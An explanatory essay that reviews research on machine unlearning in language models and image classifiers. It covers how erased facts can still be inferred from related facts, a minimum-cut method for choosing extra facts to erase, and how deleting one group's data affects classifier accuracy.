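Deep unlearning means removing a fact so thoroughly that nobody can deduce it from the model's other knowledge. In 2024, researchers tested it on invented families whose members had names, birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They fine-tuned four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on this data, then tried to erase 55 family relationships, one at a time, with four common methods. Because the families were invented, the researchers knew every fact and every rule of deduction, and could calculate which other facts had to be removed. Erasing a single relationship sometimes required removing more than ten facts.

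The researchers measured recall, the share of the facts to be forgotten that the model did forget, and accuracy, the share of the other facts that it still got right. In the first version of the example, a model that forgot only that Ann is Bea's mother would have a recall of 50%, because it also needed to forget one of the facts about Carl.

No method reached 80% on both recall and the share of other facts kept, even though each attempt had to hide only one relationship. Gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did best, keeping 77% of the other facts once recall had reached 80%. Gradient ascent could erase the target relationship alone with little damage, so the loss came from also erasing the facts it could be worked out from.

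Most of that damage was to facts about other family relationships. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones. If models in everyday use behave the same way, a woman who asks to have facts about her mother erased from a chatbot may also make it less reliable about her cousins.

Larger models did somewhat better. The researchers suggested that larger models better capture how facts relate to one another, so removing one fact also weakens the facts connected to it.

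### Real facts that the model only half knows

Real knowledge has more gaps than a set of invented families, and many deductions from it are only probable. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore measured how confident a model was in each supporting fact. They used YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts drawn mainly from Wikipedia and related sources, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tried to make each model forget 200 facts that it knew.

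After unlearning, the researchers asked the model about related facts, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. They kept the facts to which the model answered "Yes" and was reasonably confident, then looked for chains of up to three that connected the two entities in the erased fact. OpenAI's o4-mini model read the surviving facts and rated from 0 to 5 how well they supported the erased fact. The final score was the average proportional fall in this rating after unlearning, where 0 meant no fall and 1 meant that the erased fact could no longer be inferred.

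In most of the tests, the score was at least 20% lower when the judge could use the supporting facts than when it saw only the model's confidence in the erased fact. In more than half of them, it was over 30% lower. For example, negative preference optimization on the Qwen2.5 model scored 0.39 on the erased facts alone and 0.24 with the supporting facts.

Some methods scored above 0.9 even with the supporting facts, but they also changed many of the model's answers about unrelated neighbouring facts. One scored 0.90 on the Llama 3 model and left only about 18% of those answers unchanged. No method that left at least 80% of them unchanged scored above 0.59.

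In one case, a model became uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. It still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the erased fact from those two facts. This is a reasonable guess, but an architecture firm can work for a property company without designing all its buildings.

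Facts the model was less sure of also contributed to leaks. When Wei and colleagues counted only facts the model was very sure of, unlearning looked more effective, because the judge had fewer facts to reason from. A developer who checks only what a model confidently asserts could therefore miss some of the evidence for an erased fact.

The judge was told which fact to look for and given the relevant evidence, which the researchers had already collected. A real snooper might not have these advantages. Someone who doesn't know who Bea's mother is would have to think of asking about Carl. The test shows that the remaining facts are often good enough evidence for the erased one. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would find those facts, or how often the unlearned model would combine them without help.

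Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, asked unlearned models indirect questions that required reasoning. For example, they asked which continent a man's country of citizenship was in, instead of asking for the country itself. They tried six kinds of indirect question with six unlearning methods on models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The results depended heavily on the kind of question. One method reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on direct questions by 80%, but did not reduce it at all on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

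Unlearning was not always least effective on the same kind of question. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 72% on direct questions and by 89% on backward questions, but by only 33% on questions that the model could answer by ruling out alternatives. Ruling out alternatives may help the model guess, so some of those correct answers may not come from surviving knowledge. Further training can also bring back facts that a model seemed to have unlearned.

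### Finding the cheapest cut

If a developer can find the facts that support an erased one, it need not remove them all. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, propose a method that looks for the smallest sacrifice, much like the choice between Carl's mother and Carl's sister. It has three stages:

1. **Search.** Starting from one end of the target fact, a program asks the model for related facts and follows the names in its answers. It also uses a tool that detects names in the model's internal activity that the model did not write down. It continues until it reaches the other end of the target fact or the chain gets too long.
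2. **Select.** Another AI model checks whether each chain really supports the target. The program then discards any facts that the original model does not know with enough confidence.
3. **Sever.** The program gives each remaining fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, then finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. Computer scientists call this a minimum cut.

The developer then uses an ordinary unlearning method to erase the target and the facts in the cut. If a model were 95% confident that Ann is Carl's mother and 60% confident that Bea is Carl's sister, the program would select the second fact for erasure. The selection doesn't depend on who a fact is about or how much anyone needs it.

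Wang and colleagues tested this on facts about Harry Potter characters, using two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. They scored each chain by the proportional drop in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact, so a fall from 80% to 20% scored 0.75. If the model got any fact in the chain wrong, the chain scored 1.

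The table gives results for negative preference optimization with a retain set. "Nearby answers" is the share of the model's answers about unrelated neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

| Facts to forget | Qwen3.5: forgetting | Qwen3.5: nearby answers | Gemma 4: forgetting | Gemma 4: nearby answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
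| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

On Qwen3.5, the minimum cut closed more than four-fifths of the gap between forgetting only the targets and forgetting everything that supported them, and did much less damage than forgetting all of that support. On Gemma 4, it closed only about a third of the gap.

The table shows the most favourable results for Qwen3.5. With the other four unlearning methods, the minimum cut raised the model's forgetting score by only 0.10 to 0.13, and the share of nearby answers that stayed the same fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. On Gemma 4, nearby answers mostly stayed the same, but every method lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test.

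The method can only cut the chains it finds. On Gemma 4, the search found supporting chains for 76% of the targets using the model's written answers, and for 93% when it also used names from the model's internal activity. Even then, it found about half as many valid chains as a search of the researchers' own database of Harry Potter facts.

Forgetting also became less effective as the list of targets grew. The average score on Qwen3.5 across the five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues think the search may have missed more of the chains for the additional targets. A company with thousands of erasure requests would need the method to work on far longer lists.

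The scoring also cannot distinguish removing a fact from suppressing it. A model that answers wrongly about Carl's mother is scored as having fully broken that chain, even if the fact is still in its parameters.

### Which facts leak

Some facts have many more connections than others. A senator appears in thousands of articles alongside colleagues, bills and committees, while most private citizens appear in very few. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested whether such connections make facts harder to erase. They asked four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. They scored each question's entanglement by counting the names in it, giving more weight to names closely connected to the subject's central figures.

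Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer the more entangled questions correctly. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After unlearning, the result depended on the method:

- After training towards generic substitute answers, the correlation was weaker but still positive, between 0.16 and 0.33. Well-connected facts were still the most likely to leak.
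- After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other outputs, it became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. Well-connected facts were now the least likely to leak.

Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly. Substitute answers seem to hide the original connections without destroying them. The correlations are modest, though, since even one of −0.25 means that entanglement accounts for only about 6% of the variation in which questions the model answers correctly.

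To test whether entanglement causes the difference, the researchers rewrote questions to mention more connected names, such as by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. The rewritten questions raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69% after unlearning with substitute answers, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. A more specific question also gives the model a better hint, which could explain the increase but not the decrease.

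The researchers also phrased questions as if they came from someone in authority, such as a school records official. After gradient ascent, these questions produced more correct answers, by 5 to 17 percentage points, for every model and both subjects. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that entanglement protects facts from leaking, because these questions had the highest entanglement scores on average and so should have produced fewer correct answers. The wording of a question evidently matters in ways that the entanglement score does not capture.

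Shah and colleagues conclude that a public figure's information will be harder to erase than a private person's. Their results support this only for erasure using substitute answers. After gradient ascent, a private person's isolated facts might instead be the ones that survive. Neither experiment included private people, and a model may never have learned most facts about them.

### From unlearned facts to excluded ones

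If a chatbot names Ann as Bea's mother after unlearning, it may have derived the answer from the remaining facts about Carl, or it may have kept a trace of the original fact. A chatbot trained without the fact has no such trace, so differences between unlearning methods, like those Shah and colleagues found, are poor evidence about the effect of excluding data before training.

Excluding a fact from the training data can leave in other facts that imply it. If the training data includes the facts that Ann is Carl's mother and Bea is his full sister, a model could deduce that Ann is Bea's mother even if the data never included that fact. Wei and colleagues found that the facts left after erasure are often good evidence for the erased one, and this should also be true of excluded facts. To measure how often a model makes such deductions, researchers would have to compare a model trained without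 the target facts with one trained without the supporting facts as well. None of these language-model experiments made that comparison.

### When many requests come from one group

In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) retrained models without the deleted data, so their results bear directly on exclusion. They studied what happens to a group when many of its members ask for deletion. They cite research which found that wealthier and more educated people are more likely to make such requests.

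The researchers used small image classifiers and three datasets. One classifier decided whether a celebrity had blond hair, another distinguished waterbirds from land birds, and the third estimated people's ages. In each case, the researchers deleted half the training images of one group, such as Black people aged 20 to 29, and retrained the classifier. They then tested it on new images of that group, so the people in the test had not had any of their own data deleted.

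The table gives the model's accuracy on those new images. The last two columns show the proposed remedies.

| Group | Original model | Retrained without half the group | Retrained with reweighting | MIU with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% | 53.7% |
| Black people aged 20 to 29 | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% | 70.3% |

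Accuracy for the group fell by 6 to 13 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. Accuracy also seems to fall more for smaller groups. When De Min and colleagues removed 90% of the images of blond men and 90% of the images of non-blond women, the men's share of the data fell from 0.8% to 0.1%, and the model's accuracy on them fell by about 20 points. Accuracy on the women, who had made up 44% of the data, fell only slightly.

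The reweighting works much like OpenAI's correction for DALL·E 2. It makes the group's remaining images count for more, so that the group influences training as much as it did originally.

MIU, the other remedy, adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it. It weakens the link between the model's internal activity and group membership for the deleted images, and tries to preserve that link for the remaining images. It also continues ordinary training on the remaining images. Combined with reweighting, MIU restored almost all the lost accuracy for the two groups of people.

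Reweighting adds no new images, so its success with the two groups of people suggests that the remaining half of each group's images still contained most of the information the model needed about that group. Accuracy probably fell largely because the deletion changed the proportions. With fewer images of Black people in their twenties, the model would be more likely to guess that a Black person was some other age.

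Reweighting helped less with the birds. De Min and colleagues think that the model began to rely too heavily on the few remaining images.

Whether the lower accuracy is a harm depends on what the model is for. A 25-year-old whom an age check repeatedly misclassifies as a teenager would want the accuracy restored, while someone who objects to strangers guessing her age from a photograph might welcome the drop. Allouah and colleagues designed distributional unlearning to produce the kind of decline that De Min and colleagues try to prevent.

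Deleting people's images gave them only limited protection from the model. Before the deletion, the age classifier correctly classified 79% of the images that were later deleted and 71% of new images of the same group, so training on people's pictures had made it somewhat better at guessing their ages. After retraining with reweighting, it correctly classified 69% of the deleted images and 70% of the new ones. That advantage was gone, but the model could still estimate the ages of people whose images had been deleted about as well as those of anyone else in their group.
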